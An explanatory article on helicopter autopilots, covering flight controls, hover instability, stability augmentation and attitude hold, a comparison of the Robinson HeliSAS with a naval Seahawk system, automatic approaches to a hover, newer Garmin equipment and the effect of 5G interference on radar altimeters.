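# What helicopter autopilots can and cannot do: stabilisation, hovering and the decisions left to pilots

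## How a helicopter is flown and what its autopilot consists of

A helicopter autopilot moves the flight controls to steady the aircraft or fly it along a path the pilot has chosen. Engineers call the set of sensors, computers and actuators an automatic flight control system (AFCS); an actuator is a motor or hydraulic piston that moves a control. The simplest systems damp the aircraft's wobble while the pilot flies by hand. The most capable can follow a route, descend towards the sea and stop in a hover at a chosen height with nobody touching the controls. Pilots still decide whether the weather is good enough, whether to continue an approach, how to keep clear of masts and hills, and where to land.

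Autopilots matter more to helicopters than to most aeroplanes, because an aeroplane will usually hold its attitude (its angle to the horizon) if the pilot lets go of the controls. Helicopter pilots learn from their first day never to let go, according to Helicopter Maintenance Magazine's *Understanding Helicopter Automatic Flight Control Systems (AFCS)*.

### The three controls

The pilot works three controls at once, using both hands and both feet. *Helicopter Flight Controls*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for pilots, describes the collective, a lever to the left of the seat. Raising it increases the pitch angle of all the main rotor blades by the same amount, so the rotor produces more lift. The steeper blades also meet more drag, so the engine must deliver more power to keep the rotor from slowing. On turbine helicopters, a governor makes that adjustment.

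The cyclic, the stick between the pilot's knees, changes the pitch angle of each blade as the blade travels round, so that the blades ride higher on one side of the circle than on the other. This tilts the disc traced by the blades in the direction the pilot pushes the stick. Because the rotor behaves like a gyroscope, a blade rises or sinks about a quarter of a turn after its angle changes, so the linkage makes each change a quarter of a turn early. Thrust acts at right angles to the disc, so tilting the disc forwards or sideways pulls the helicopter in that direction.

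The pedals counter torque by changing the pitch angle of the tail rotor's blades. As the engine drives the main rotor one way, the fuselage tends to turn the other way, and the small tail rotor pushes sideways to stop it. In a hover, the pilot uses the pedals to point the nose. At cruising speed, the pilot turns by banking with the cyclic and uses the pedals only to keep the fuselage lined up with the airflow.

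Moving any one of these controls requires adjusting the other two. Suppose a hovering helicopter, whose rotor turns counter-clockwise seen from above, has to rise a few feet. The pilot raises the collective, and the extra torque swings the nose to the right. Pressing the left pedal stops the swing by increasing the tail rotor's thrust, but that thrust also pushes the whole aircraft to the right, a drift described in Aircraft Systems Tech's *Helicopter Flight Conditions*. The pilot therefore tilts the main rotor a little further left. More of the rotor's thrust now acts sideways instead of upwards, so the pilot has to raise the collective slightly again.

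At low speed, this circle of corrections can take all of a pilot's attention. Griffith (1980), in *Commercial Rotorcraft Automatic Controls*, an engineer's paper from the autopilot maker Sperry, reported that pilots trying to hold a steady path near the hover quickly became overloaded, even when equipment steadied the aircraft's attitude and displayed steering commands. Some of these corrections are easy to automate, though. In the 1950s, a team at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, England, put a sensor on the collective lever and fed its signal to the pedals' motor. Curties reports in *Part II Flight Development* that pilots could then go from an unpowered descent to a hover with their feet off the pedals and only a small change of heading. The team made this a regular part of its demonstrations.

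### Why a hovering helicopter does not settle

A tilted helicopter does not swing back to level like a pendulum, even though its fuselage hangs beneath the rotor. *An Introduction to the Physical Aspects of Helicopter Stability*, a report by Gessow and Amer for the US government's aeronautical research agency, explains that the rotor tilts with the helicopter. The thrust still passes through the centre of gravity, so nothing turns the aircraft upright.

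When a gust rolls the helicopter to the right, its thrust leans right and it starts to slide that way. The blade advancing into the sideways airflow then meets faster air than the retreating blade, which tilts the disc to the left, away from the direction of travel. The tilted thrust rolls the fuselage back towards level. But the helicopter is still sliding right when it reaches level, so it keeps rolling until it leans left. That lean stops the slide, then starts one to the left, and the cycle repeats.

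Two quantities set the pace of the swing. One is the strength of the rolling moment (the turning effect) that a given speed of drift produces. The other is damping, the moment that opposes rotation, which arises because the disc takes a little time to follow when the fuselage tilts. Gessow and Amer give the delay in seconds as

16 / (γΩ)

where Ω is the rotor's speed in radians per second and γ compares the air forces on a blade with the blade's inertia. With illustrative values of 8 for γ and 25 for Ω, about four turns a second, the delay is 0.08 seconds. A fuselage rolling at 10 degrees per second then leaves the thrust less than one degree behind, which makes for a feeble brake. Gessow and Amer considered most single-rotor helicopters of their day, small ones especially, to have too little damping.

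If the fuselage had no inertia, the time for one full swing would be

P = 2π √(D / gS)

where D is the damping moment per unit of rotation rate, S is the moment per unit of drift speed, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. More damping makes the swing slower, and a stronger reaction to drift makes it quicker. In this idealised case the swing would neither grow nor fade. A real fuselage takes time to start and stop rotating, so each correction arrives late and the next swing is wider. Designers can slow the growth with heavier blades, a rotor mounted higher above the centre of gravity or a fuselage with less inertia, but each of those has its price in a working aircraft.

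In practice the pilot stops the swing before it develops. *Stability and Control*, a Navy Flight Manuals training text, warns students that the controls respond with a delay and that the rotors create their own gusts, so a hover needs constant correction. In the 1950s the Farnborough team asked military crews why they wanted an autopilot. Curties found that they wanted one for many different tasks but for much the same reason, which was that the concentration needed to fly an unstable aircraft soon tires the pilot. The team divided the pilot's work into choosing the flight path and keeping the aircraft stable, and set out to automate stabilisation first.

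### The layers of an autopilot

Most helicopter autopilots still follow that order, with stability at the bottom and path-following built on top.

The innermost layer is the stability augmentation system (SAS). Its gyros sense rotation, and small, fast actuators in the linkage between stick and rotor oppose that rotation without moving the stick. Pilots fly with their hands on the controls in this mode. According to Polak's guide for maintenance engineers, *SAS, Autopilots and Flight Directors*, they tend to choose it for low, slow manoeuvring before a landing.

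The next layer, attitude hold, allows the pilot to let go of the cyclic stick. It compares the measured pitch and roll angles with the angles the pilot last set, and moves the same actuators to bring the helicopter back to them. When a correction has to last, for instance because burning fuel has shifted the aircraft's balance, a slower trim actuator moves the stick itself to a new resting position, which leaves the fast actuators free to deal with the next gust.

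Farnborough's test flights show what the second layer adds to the first. The team first fitted a Whirlwind helicopter with a stabiliser that used only the rate of rotation. The Whirlwind could then fly hands-off, which it could not do before, but it kept rocking slowly through about three degrees either way. In theory, the stabiliser also needed a signal proportional to the angle. The first attempt to add one made the aircraft swing more and more widely, and the team traced the fault to the motor that calculated the angle from the rate. After they replaced the motor with a simple electrical circuit, the helicopter could fly hands-off across its whole range of speeds.

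In coupled mode, the outermost layer, the autopilot compares the helicopter's height, heading, speed or position with a chosen target and changes the pitch and roll angles, and on some aircraft the collective, to close the gap. A computer called the flight director works out these steering commands and can also display them as bars on an instrument for the pilot to follow by hand. Coupled flight generally depends on attitude hold, since the autopilot steers by giving attitude hold a new angle to maintain. Polak writes that once the modes are engaged, the pilot becomes "an avionics system manager" who sets up the route and checks that the equipment follows it.

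Light and naval helicopters differ a good deal in how strongly each layer of the autopilot reacts and how much of a control's travel it can command (its authority).

### Three axes or four

A three-axis autopilot controls pitch, roll and yaw (the swing of the nose to left or right). A four-axis autopilot also operates the collective, and so controls power.

The difference between three-axis and four-axis autopilots is easy to miss in cruise. A three-axis autopilot can hold height by raising or lowering the nose, provided that the pilot sets enough power to keep the speed up. Griffith put the minimum speed at about 60 knots (110 km/h) for the systems he described. At lower speeds, raising the nose to stop a descent may make the helicopter sink faster, because it slows down and needs more power to fly very slowly than at a moderate speed. A four-axis autopilot avoids this problem by holding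 speed with pitch and height with the collective at the same time.

In a hover, only the collective can hold height, because raising the nose sends the helicopter backwards. Farnborough's three-axis equipment had a setting named "hover", but it only kept the heading fixed and the aircraft steady. The pilot still controlled height and position.

A hovering autopilot needs a reliable way to measure low speeds as well as a fourth axis, because ordinary airspeed sensors are unreliable below about 40 knots. Griffith calculated speed from accelerometers, using a gyro to determine which way was down. Other designers used Doppler radar, which measures movement over the surface from the change in frequency of its echoes. The system must also steer differently at low speed. As the helicopter slowed to around 60 knots, Sperry's system stopped steering by banking and began to hold the heading with the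 tail rotor, which the pedals control.

### Visual and instrument conditions

A pilot can control the aircraft by looking outside in visual conditions, but in instrument conditions cloud or fog hides the horizon and the pilot must rely on the instruments. A dark night over the sea can provide almost as few visual cues, even when the official visibility is good.

An unstable aircraft is hard to fly on instruments because the pilot has to read several dials and constantly make corrections from them. Curties thought the task almost impossible without a stabiliser. Owners of small civil helicopters could not afford suitable equipment until the 1970s. In January 1975 the FAA approved the Gazelle, a light helicopter, for instrument flight by a single pilot with a Sperry autopilot. Griffith describes this as the first unrestricted approval of its kind for a production helicopter. By 1980 helicopters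 could join aeroplane traffic in cloud and descend to a runway on radio guidance, but hovering and slow flight still required clear weather. An artificial horizon, which displays pitch and roll, shows that the helicopter is level but not whether it is sliding sideways.

Navies had met this problem earlier, because a helicopter hunting submarines has to hover low over the sea while it lowers a sonar on a cable. The first autopilots were gyro-based. *Naval Helicopter History Timeline 1950 till 1960*, from the Naval Helicopter Association Historical Society, records that the US Navy flew a helicopter with a single-axis autopilot at Philadelphia on 7 August 1950 and with three-axis control on 23 September. A former crew member recalls in HistoryNet that a decade later, squadrons flying the Navy's HSS-1 still could not hover without seeing the surface. Its successor, the HSS-1N, could do so with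 Doppler radar and a radar altimeter, which measures height above the surface directly below. From 100 feet and 60 knots, it flew itself into a hover "hands off" (Naval Helicopter Association Historical Society, 2023). The Sea King, which first flew on 11 March 1959 and joined the fleet in September 1961, had an automatic approach and hover system from the start.

### Four stages of a task

Modern equipment does part of the choosing of a path, so Curties's division between choosing a path and keeping the aircraft stable is too coarse for it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a finer division into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

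A charter pilot might fly a helicopter with a four-axis autopilot from a coastal airport to an inland one under low cloud. Before departure, the pilot reads the forecast, judges whether the cloud will stay high enough for a landing and decides to go, all without help from the autopilot.

In cruise, the pilot selects a height of 3,000 feet, and sinking air pushes the helicopter 40 feet below it. The autopilot reads the altimeter, subtracts the reading from 3,000, uses a fixed rule to calculate how far to raise the collective, and raises it. It carries out all four stages faster and more consistently than a person would. But the pilot chose the height after looking at a chart and allowing for the hills, and if the pilot had misread the chart, the autopilot would have held the wrong height just as accurately.

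Near the destination the autopilot follows two radio beams that mark the way down to the runway. The pilot may not descend below a minimum height without seeing the runway or its lights. At that height the pilot looks out, sees only grey and decides on a go-around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away. The pilot presses a button once to start the climb, and the autopilot flies it. Here the pilot gathered the information, analysed it and made the decision, and the autopilot carried it out. On the second attempt the pilot sees the lights and takes over by hand, then notices a fuel truck on the intended parking spot and sets down on another.

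Other equipment divides the stages between computer and pilot at different points. When the pilot follows the flight director's bars by hand, the computer carries out every stage except moving the controls. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of ground and obstacles and sounds an alert, but leaves the decision and the manoeuvre to the pilot. An autopilot can therefore be controlling height with almost no help from the pilot while doing nothing to avoid a mast ahead.

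Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A pilot who no longer holds the height by hand must check that the autopilot is holding it and notice quickly if it stops. In a crew of two, the pilot flying controls the helicopter or its autopilot, while the pilot monitoring checks the instruments and runs the checklists.

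## Two autopilots compared: one in a light Robinson that cannot hover, one in a naval helicopter that can

Robinson Helicopter Company builds small helicopters that flying schools and private owners often choose. For years, buyers could add HeliSAS, a light autopilot that moves only the cyclic. *Aviation Electrician's Mate 3&2*, a US Navy training manual for sailors who maintain aircraft electrics, describes a much larger system that moves all the controls and can bring a helicopter from cruising flight to a hover 40 feet above the sea. The two systems steady the aircraft in much the same way, but they differ in which controls they can move and what their sensors measure, and these differences matter in a hover.

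### HeliSAS works the cyclic alone

According to Genesys Aerosystems' *Stability Augmentation System and Autopilot Pilot's Operating Handbook* (2016), HeliSAS has two electric servos, one for pitch and one for roll. Each connects to the cyclic through an electromagnetic clutch. A computer under the pilot's seat drives the servos, using pitch and roll angles from the aircraft's attitude instrument and readings from the computer's own gyros and accelerometers.

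The basic mode is called SAS, but besides damping rotation it holds the pitch and roll angles the helicopter had when the pilot switched it on. On most other autopilots, this would count as attitude hold. The pilot feels it as a light spring that centres the stick. To change attitude, the pilot pushes against the spring and then presses a button on the stick to make the new angle the target. A few pounds of force override the servos without switching the system off. Gripping the stick tightly is a mistake, because HeliSAS works by moving it slightly inside the pilot's hand.

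Pilots can switch SAS on before liftoff and leave it on until after touchdown, even during a descent without engine power. In the Robinsons, it accepts target angles of up to about 10 degrees. If the pilot engages it at a steeper angle, it gently levels the helicopter. Genesys calls this a "panic button" and gave the system no separate on-off switch, so that it is available whenever the avionics have power.

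The autopilot modes build on SAS. One turns the helicopter to a chosen heading, banking no more than 20 degrees, and another follows a satellite or radio course. One mode holds a barometric altitude, and another follows the slope down to a runway. All of them need more than 44 knots (81 km/h). *Autopilot* (2023), a chapter of Robinson Helicopter Company's R44 maintenance manual, gives an upper limit of 130 knots. At the minimum height on an instrument approach, the pilot switches the modes off and slows down with SAS alone.

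### Why it cannot hold a hover

HeliSAS has no motor on the collective, so it holds height only by pitching the nose up or down and leaves the pilot to set the power. If an R44 pilot cruising in altitude hold lowers the collective a little and forgets to raise it again, the helicopter starts to sink, HeliSAS raises the nose, and the speed falls. Eventually the helicopter is flying so slowly that raising the nose makes the shortage of power worse.

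With the older software, altitude hold disengages at 44 knots. To keep the helicopter from flying too slowly, the newer version disengages altitude hold, sets a target of two degrees nose-down and sounds a single beep. The helicopter then stops losing speed to hold its altitude, but it may descend, and only the pilot can add the missing power.

Below 44 knots the pilot still has SAS, and Genesys notes that in light winds a helicopter can hover without the pilot moving the cyclic. The pilot works the collective and pedals while HeliSAS holds the fuselage at the same angle. But HeliSAS has no mode that corrects movement over the ground, so if the wind strengthens, the helicopter begins to drift while the servos keep holding that angle. Genesys therefore expects the pilot to make small, occasional corrections.

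### Why the pilot must take over at once

Genesys designed HeliSAS to switch itself off when its safety monitors detect a fault, before the stick has moved far. Four beeps then sound in the headset. One processor drives the servos while a second runs the same calculations without driving them.

Switching off protects the pilot from a servo that pushes the wrong way, but it leaves nobody flying an unstable helicopter if the pilot has been cruising with hands off the cyclic. Even a small movement of the cyclic can start a fairly rapid roll. At 10 degrees per second, for example, the helicopter would reach a 30-degree bank in three seconds, hardly longer than it takes to put down a chart and find the cyclic. The handbook therefore tells pilots to be ready to take over immediately and to keep watching the aircraft's attitude while the system is working.

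It also requires a hand on the cyclic below 44 knots when the helicopter is close to the ground, and recommends one near the maximum speed, where a failure is more critical. Some types carry a backup HeliSAS, which engages automatically and holds the attitude the helicopter had when the main system failed. The pilot should keep a hand on the cyclic when only the backup is left.

Smaller faults disable less of the system. If the radio signal for a course disappears, HeliSAS rolls the helicopter level and keeps holding altitude. If the altitude sensor fails, it holds the heading and the current pitch angle. A single beep means that a mode has disengaged but SAS is still on.

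### From gyro to rotor in the naval system

The Navy's system almost certainly belongs to the SH-60B Seahawk, a ship-based relative of the Army's Black Hawk. The aircraft has a motor-driven tailplane, and its crew includes an airborne tactical officer, or "ATO" in Navy usage. Two newer Seahawks have since replaced the SH-60B, according to The War Zone's *Veteran Navy Pilot Shares 10 Interesting Things About Flying Seahawk Helicopters*, so the figures describe older equipment.

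When a gust pitches the nose up, a rate gyro converts the rotation into an electrical signal. An amplifier filters out any sustained rotation, which usually means the pilot is manoeuvring on purpose. The remaining signal opens a valve, and hydraulic pressure moves a piston in the linkage between stick and rotor, tilting the rotor to oppose the rotation. Unlike a HeliSAS correction, this does not move the pilot's stick. If hydraulic pressure to the actuator fails, a spring-loaded lock holds the piston at its centre and the linkage works like an ordinary set of rods.

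For rate damping, the simplest feedback law is

δ = −k₁ q

Here q is the pitch rate in degrees per second, with nose-up positive. The correction δ is a percentage of the cyclic's full travel, with backward positive, and the gain k₁ sets how strongly the system reacts. The minus sign makes the correction oppose the rotation. If k₁ is 0.5 and a gust pitches the nose up at 4 degrees per second, the actuator makes a 2 percent forward correction. Once the rotation stops, q and the correction are both zero, even if the nose is 3 degrees too high.

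Attitude hold adds a term for the angle:

δ = −k₁ q − k₂ (θ − θ₀)

The measured pitch angle is θ, the target is θ₀, and k₂ is the gain on the difference between them. With k₂ at 1, a nose 3 degrees too high produces a 3 percent forward correction, and the nose starts to come down. When it is 2 degrees above the target and dropping at 2 degrees per second, the angle term contributes 2 percent forward and the rate term 1 percent backward, for a net correction of 1 percent forward. The nose therefore slows down before it reaches the target. Without the rate term, it would arrive at full speed and swing past. The same law works for roll. These gains are illustrative, and real designs add filters and change the gains with airspeed.

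The angle can come from a gyro that keeps track of the vertical, as it does in the Seahawk. A cheaper method is to add up the rotation since the pilot last set the target:

θ − θ₀ = ∫ q dt

The Navy's TH-57 training helicopter used this method. CNATRA's *MINISTAB System Description*, written for the Navy's student pilots, explains that the equipment can hold an attitude for several minutes, but errors build up until the pilot resets it. A gyro error of 0.01 degrees per second would grow to an attitude error of 3 degrees after five minutes.

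Students also stopped this system from holding attitude by making too many corrections themselves. The system suspends attitude hold whenever the pilot pushes the stick against its springs or the aircraft rotates faster than 1.5 degrees per second, and it waits almost a second before resuming. If a student keeps making small adjustments, attitude hold never resumes, while the rate damping resists each adjustment.

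### Small fast motors and large slow ones

The Seahawk has two SAS channels, an analogue one called SAS 1 and a digital one called SAS 2. According to *Aviation Electrician's Mate 3&2*, each can command 5 percent of a control's travel, so together they can command 10 percent. If SAS 1 works alone, its gain doubles but its authority stays at 5 percent.

Doubling the gain preserves the response to small disturbances. If a gust requires a 4 percent correction, each channel normally supplies 2 percent, and SAS 1 alone can supply all 4. If a gust requires 8 percent, the two channels together can supply it, but SAS 1 alone stops at 5 and the pilot has to supply the other 3.

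The limit exists because an actuator can fail by running to the end of its travel at full speed, a failure called a hardover. USHST's *Loss-of-Control In-Flight Mitigation through Installation of Stability Augmentation and Autopilot Systems* (2021), a report by a volunteer team from the US government and the helicopter industry, warns that a fast actuator with large authority could put the aircraft beyond recovery. Designers can restrict the actuator's travel, speed or both so that a pilot can recover from a hardover in any condition they foresee. If there are two channels, the working one also counteracts the faulty one.

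However, five or ten percent of travel is too little to fly a helicopter from cruise to hover, so the Seahawk also has trim actuators, which can move all four controls (the cyclic in both directions, the collective and the pedals) through their full range, but only at 10 percent of travel per second, according to *Aviation Electrician's Mate 3&2*. A runaway trim actuator would take ten seconds to go from one end to the other, and the pilot would see and feel the control moving. The crew can overpower both the SAS and the trim, though close to the water they have less time to notice that they need to.

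HeliSAS uses one pair of servos for both jobs. For protection, it relies on the pilot being able to overpower the servos easily and on monitors that disengage them quickly.

### Heading and height

To hold a heading, the Seahawk's computer compares the current heading with the one at the moment the pilot last took both feet off the pedal switches, and moves the pedals to remove the difference. It also reads the position of the collective to correct for changes in torque. The Farnborough team had flown the same idea in the 1950s. In a turn above 50 knots, the computer stops holding the heading and instead keeps the nose lined up with the airflow.

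The pitch channel also switches modes at about the same speed, holding the pitch angle that the pilot has set below 50 knots and an airspeed above 50. Gusts make the airspeed reading fluctuate, so the computer uses an accelerometer for quick changes and corrects it with the airspeed sensor through a three-second filter.

With the cyclic controlling speed, the collective can hold height. *Aviation Electrician's Mate 3&2* describes two height references the pilot can choose between. Barometric altitude hold works at any altitude and airspeed. Radar altitude hold works from the surface up to 5,000 feet above it, and if radar hold fails, barometric hold engages. In both modes the computer combines height, its rate of change and vertical acceleration to move the collective. It also monitors engine torque and will not raise the collective enough to push torque above 116 percent.

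The Army's manual for the Chinook, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, recommends radar height for hovering and for flight over water, because it is more precise there, and barometric height for forward flight over land. A helicopter holding radar height over hills would climb and descend with the terrain. Barometric hold follows a level of air pressure, which may drift by more than a crew hovering at 40 feet over the sea can accept. Radar hold depends on the radar altimeter reading correctly.

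### Why a steady attitude is not a hover

A helicopter can hold its heading, its height and a perfectly steady attitude and still wander into a ship's mast. Suppose it leans one degree away from the angle at which it would stay put. To hold height, the vertical part of the rotor's thrust has to equal the weight:

T cos θ = m g

The horizontal part accelerates the helicopter sideways:

T sin θ = m a

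Here T is the thrust, m the helicopter's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), θ the unwanted tilt and a the sideways acceleration. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

a = g tan θ

For one degree, a is 0.17 m/s². If nothing slows the helicopter, it covers ½ a t² metres in t seconds, or 8.6 metres in the first 10. By then it is moving at 1.7 m/s, a little over 3 knots.

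The gyros do not detect this because the helicopter is not rotating, so q is zero. If the pilot set the tilted angle as the target, θ − θ₀ is also zero, and attitude hold makes no correction.

An error of one degree is easy to make, because the right angle for a hover changes with the wind. In practice, with its attitude fixed, the sliding helicopter settles to a steady speed because its drag grows and the rotor disc tilts back against the motion, as Gessow and Amer described. It does not stop or return to where it started.

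At low speeds, the Seahawk's SAS 2 uses fore-and-aft and sideways acceleration as well as attitude to reduce drift, a function called hover augmentation or gust alleviation. It can react to a gust before the helicopter has moved far. But acceleration is zero whether the helicopter is standing still or sliding at a steady 3 knots, so an autopilot needs a measurement of speed or position to stay in one place for minutes.

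### Measuring speed and position

Given a speed, the autopilot can adjust the target for attitude hold:

θ₀ = θₕ + k₃ (v − v₀)

In this equation, v is the forward speed over the surface, v₀ the desired speed (zero for a hover), θₕ the autopilot's estimate of the angle needed to hover, and k₃ a gain. If k₃ is 2 degrees per m/s and the helicopter creeps forward from a hover at half a metre per second, the target angle rises by one degree and the helicopter slows down.

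That still leaves an error if θₕ is wrong. If a change in wind made the correct angle one degree higher than the estimate, the helicopter would keep sliding at half a metre per second, the speed at which the autopilot adds the extra degree of tilt. Designers therefore add an integrator, which accumulates the remaining speed error and keeps changing the tilt until the error disappears. *Pitch Channel*, on another of the Navy's helicopter systems, describes an integrator that increases its correction until the Doppler speed equals the selected speed.

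Doppler radar measures speed over the surface with an error that doesn't grow over time, but individual readings are noisy. Over water, it measures speed relative to a surface that may be moving, which suits a crew above a drifting swimmer better than one beside a fixed platform. Very smooth water can also return too weak an echo.

Inertial sensors have nearly the opposite fault, because their signal is smooth but their errors build up. Adding up an accelerometer's readings over time gives the speed, but it also adds up any constant error, so an error of 0.02 m/s² becomes a false speed of 6 m/s after five minutes. Tilting an accelerometer can also produce the same reading as a real acceleration. If the gyros' estimate of vertical is off by one degree, part of gravity appears as an acceleration of 0.17 m/s², the same figure as in the earlier drift example.

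The Seahawk combines the two. It takes short-term changes of speed from the accelerometers and corrects them with the Doppler radar through a seven-second filter, according to *Aviation Electrician's Mate 3&2*. In its simplest form, such a filter updates the estimated speed v by

dv/dt = a + (d − v) / τ

where a is the measured acceleration, d the Doppler speed and τ the filter time, 7 seconds. An accelerometer error of 0.02 m/s² now produces a constant speed error of 0.02 × 7, or 0.14 m/s, instead of one that keeps growing. A false Doppler reading of 2 m/s that lasts a tenth of a second shifts the estimate by only about 0.03 m/s.

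The Seahawk's hover mode holds a speed over the surface, not a spot, so the crew has to correct any slow drift. Even at 0.14 m/s, a helicopter moves more than 8 metres in a minute. Helicopters that hunt submarines can also measure their position using the cable of a lowered sonar, which leans when the helicopter moves away from the point above the sonar. *Pitch Channel* describes an autopilot that compares the cable's angle with the vertical and flies the helicopter to keep the cable upright.

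Satellite navigation gives position directly, and its error does not accumulate. Individual fixes can still wander by a few metres, and terrain, buildings or jamming can block the signal. Inertial sensors can then track position for a time. The Army's Apache manual, *TM 1-1520-238-10*, explains that how far the hover position marker drifts depends on which inertial sensor is in use and whether satellite navigation is working.

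### An automatic approach, second by second

For an automatic approach, the Seahawk's pilot selects a hover height, normally between 40 and 200 feet, and presses a button. The helicopter can start at any airspeed and altitude. In the final part of the approach it slows by 1 knot every second while descending at 120 feet per minute, or 2 feet every second. It therefore loses 2 feet of height for every knot of speed, and the whole path follows from

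h = h₀ + 2v

where h is the height in feet, h₀ the selected hover height and v the speed over the surface in knots. For a hover at 80 feet, a helicopter flying at 80 knots should begin to slow down at 240 feet.

A helicopter that starts above this path first descends at 360 feet per minute until it is within 50 feet of the path, then at 120 feet per minute until it meets it. If it starts at 500 feet and 80 knots and holds that speed until it meets the path, the approach goes as follows.

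| Stage | Height | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast descent | 500 to 290 feet | 80 knots | 35 seconds |
| Slow descent | 290 to 240 feet | 80 knots | 25 seconds |
| Descent while slowing | 240 to 80 feet | 80 to 0 knots | 80 seconds |

The approach takes two minutes and twenty seconds and covers about 2.2 nautical miles (4.1 km). A helicopter that starts below the path holds its radar height and slows down until it meets the path. If it started at 150 feet and 80 knots, it would stay at 150 feet until it had slowed to 35 knots.

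The hover mode takes over when the speed is down to 1 knot and the height is within 2 feet of the selected value. The pilot can then change the height with a knob and add up to 10 knots in any direction with a switch on the stick. If the pilot allows it, a crew member working the rescue hoist can also move the helicopter from a separate panel, at up to 5 knots. Another button starts an automatic departure, in which the helicopter accelerates by 2 knots per second to 100 knots and climbs at 480 feet per minute to 500 feet.

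The sensors that guide the autopilot measure the helicopter's own motion and its height above whatever is directly below. None of them detects a ship or a rig ahead, so the crew has to find more than two miles of clear water in a straight line before pressing the button.

### What newer civil autopilots add

Civil helicopters have had automatic hovering for decades, mainly for rescue at sea. *Civil Development and Certification of a Helicopter Automatic Approach and Hover System* records that Sikorsky and Honeywell began work in April 1989 on an all-weather rescue version of the S-76 that used Doppler radar to control its speed. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the larger S-92A cover similar modes for offshore use in areas clear of obstructions.

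According to USHST, a four-axis autopilot can hold speed and height together, fly an approach down to a hover, and keep a set height there by radar altimeter. Because the system controls power, a button that levels the helicopter after the pilot has become disoriented can also make it hold a constant altitude or climb steadily. But a motor on the collective can overload the engine or gearbox, so the autopilot may need a link to the engine's computer, and its makers must guard against more failures. USHST judged fly-by-wire too complex and expensive to consider for small helicopters.

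In June 2025, Robinson Helicopter Company (2025) announced FAA approval of the Garmin GFC 600H autopilot for the R66 and made it standard on new R66s. The standard version moves only the cyclic, as HeliSAS does, yet it can hold position over the ground in a hover. To do this it uses GPS position, which HeliSAS does not use for this purpose. Robinson Helicopter Company's R66 maintenance manual of March 2026 lists a GPS position source as a requirement for both the hover mode and the mode that holds a speed over the ground.

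Vertical, a helicopter magazine, tried the system in flight. After lifting into a hover, the pilot presses and releases a button on the stick, and position hold engages automatically if the helicopter is not moving over the ground. The pilot still has to control height with the collective. Garmin designed the mode for winds of up to 17 knots from any direction. The magazine's crew flew in only about a third of that wind, and the helicopter stayed in place without difficulty.

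An optional third servo, which works the pedals, costs $25,000, according to AIN's *Garmin GFC 600H Helicopter Autopilot Certified in Robinson R66* (2025). The servo holds the heading in a hover and corrects for torque as the pilot raises and lowers the collective.

Some of the Garmin's protections run even when the pilot is flying by hand. The system nudges the stick when the helicopter pitches or banks too far, and reacts when a manoeuvre takes too much load off the rotor. Near the ground, it warns the pilot and changes the helicopter's pitch to help it climb back to a safe altitude. Pilots can turn some of these functions off only by pulling a circuit breaker. David Smith, Robinson's president, told AIN that the company deliberately made the system hard to switch off. After watching several cockpit videos of disoriented pilots, very often in fatal accidents, Smith had most hope for the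 button that returns the helicopter to straight and level flight. The company set up a two-day class on the new equipment, and the FAA drafted a revision of its R66 pilot-training report to cover it.

Robinson has announced a larger helicopter, the R88, which is to have a four-axis autopilot as standard. Robinson lists hover assist, a level button and protection against flying too slowly or too fast among the autopilot's features. An autopilot with a motor on the collective can add power when the speed falls, whereas HeliSAS can only lower the nose and sound a beep.

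## Radar altimeters and the 5G restrictions: when the autopilot may not be trusted with height

An autopilot that uses a radar altimeter to hover will hold the wrong height if the altimeter's reading is wrong. In December 2021 the FAA prohibited automatic hovering in parts of the United States because 5G phone signals on nearby frequencies could corrupt that reading. In June 2023 it extended the ban to all 48 contiguous states for helicopters without an altimeter protected against this interference.

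### From an echo to a height

A radar altimeter sends a radio signal downwards and calculates the height from the time the echo takes to return. From 150 feet the round trip lasts about 305 billionths of a second, which is awkward to time directly. Many altimeters therefore transmit continuously while sweeping the frequency steadily upwards. By the time an echo arrives, the transmitter is sending a slightly higher frequency. Mixing the two signals produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies, called the beat frequency.

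The signal travels down and back, so the echo's delay is 2h/c, where h is the height and c the speed of light. If the frequency rises by B hertz during a sweep of T seconds, it rises at a rate of B/T. Multiplying the delay by that rate gives the beat frequency:

f = 2hB / (cT)

Take an illustrative sweep of 100 MHz in 10 milliseconds. At 150 feet, or 45.7 metres,

f = (2 × 45.7 × 100,000,000) / (300,000,000 × 0.01)

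which is about 3,050 Hz, or 3 kHz. At 40 feet the tone drops to about 810 Hz. Each foot of height is worth about 20 Hz.

Vertical movement also shifts the echo's frequency slightly. In a helicopter descending at 2 feet per second, like the Seahawk near the end of its automatic approach, the altimeter would read nearly a foot too low. If the altimeter then sweeps the frequency back down, the error has the opposite sign, and averaging the readings from the two sweeps removes it.

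### Why a hover over water depends on it

Near sea level, air pressure falls by about one hectopascal for every 27 feet of height. If the pressure around a helicopter is one hectopascal lower than the latest report from the shore, its barometric altimeter reads 27 feet too high, and an autopilot using it to hold 40 feet would hover at 13. A radar altimeter avoids this error. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Various Helicopters* (2021), automatic hovering uses radar altimeters because they are more precise.

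A radar altimeter measures only the height above whatever is directly below. If a helicopter flies at 200 feet over the sea towards a 300-foot cliff, the altimeter will show 200 feet almost until the helicopter hits the rock. An Irish rescue crew met this danger in 2017 when flying low towards an island they had not seen. If a helicopter instead flies out to sea, crossing the cliff edge 50 feet above the grass, its radar height jumps to 350 feet, and an autopilot holding radar height would begin to descend.

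The echo also does not identify the surface. If a ship with a deck 30 feet above the water passes under a helicopter hovering at 80 feet, the reading drops to 50 feet and the autopilot climbs. The crew may want this, but the autopilot would also climb for any other solid object of that height.

An altimeter that reads wrongly is harder to deal with than one that stops working. If the reading is too high by an error e, the autopilot settles where the reading matches the selected height h₀, so the true height is

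h = h₀ − e

If the radar altimeter reads 30 feet too high, a helicopter set to hover at 80 feet descends to 50. If it reads 45 feet too high, a helicopter set to hover at 40 feet descends into the sea. A wrong but plausible reading may not trigger the Seahawk's automatic switch to barometric hold.

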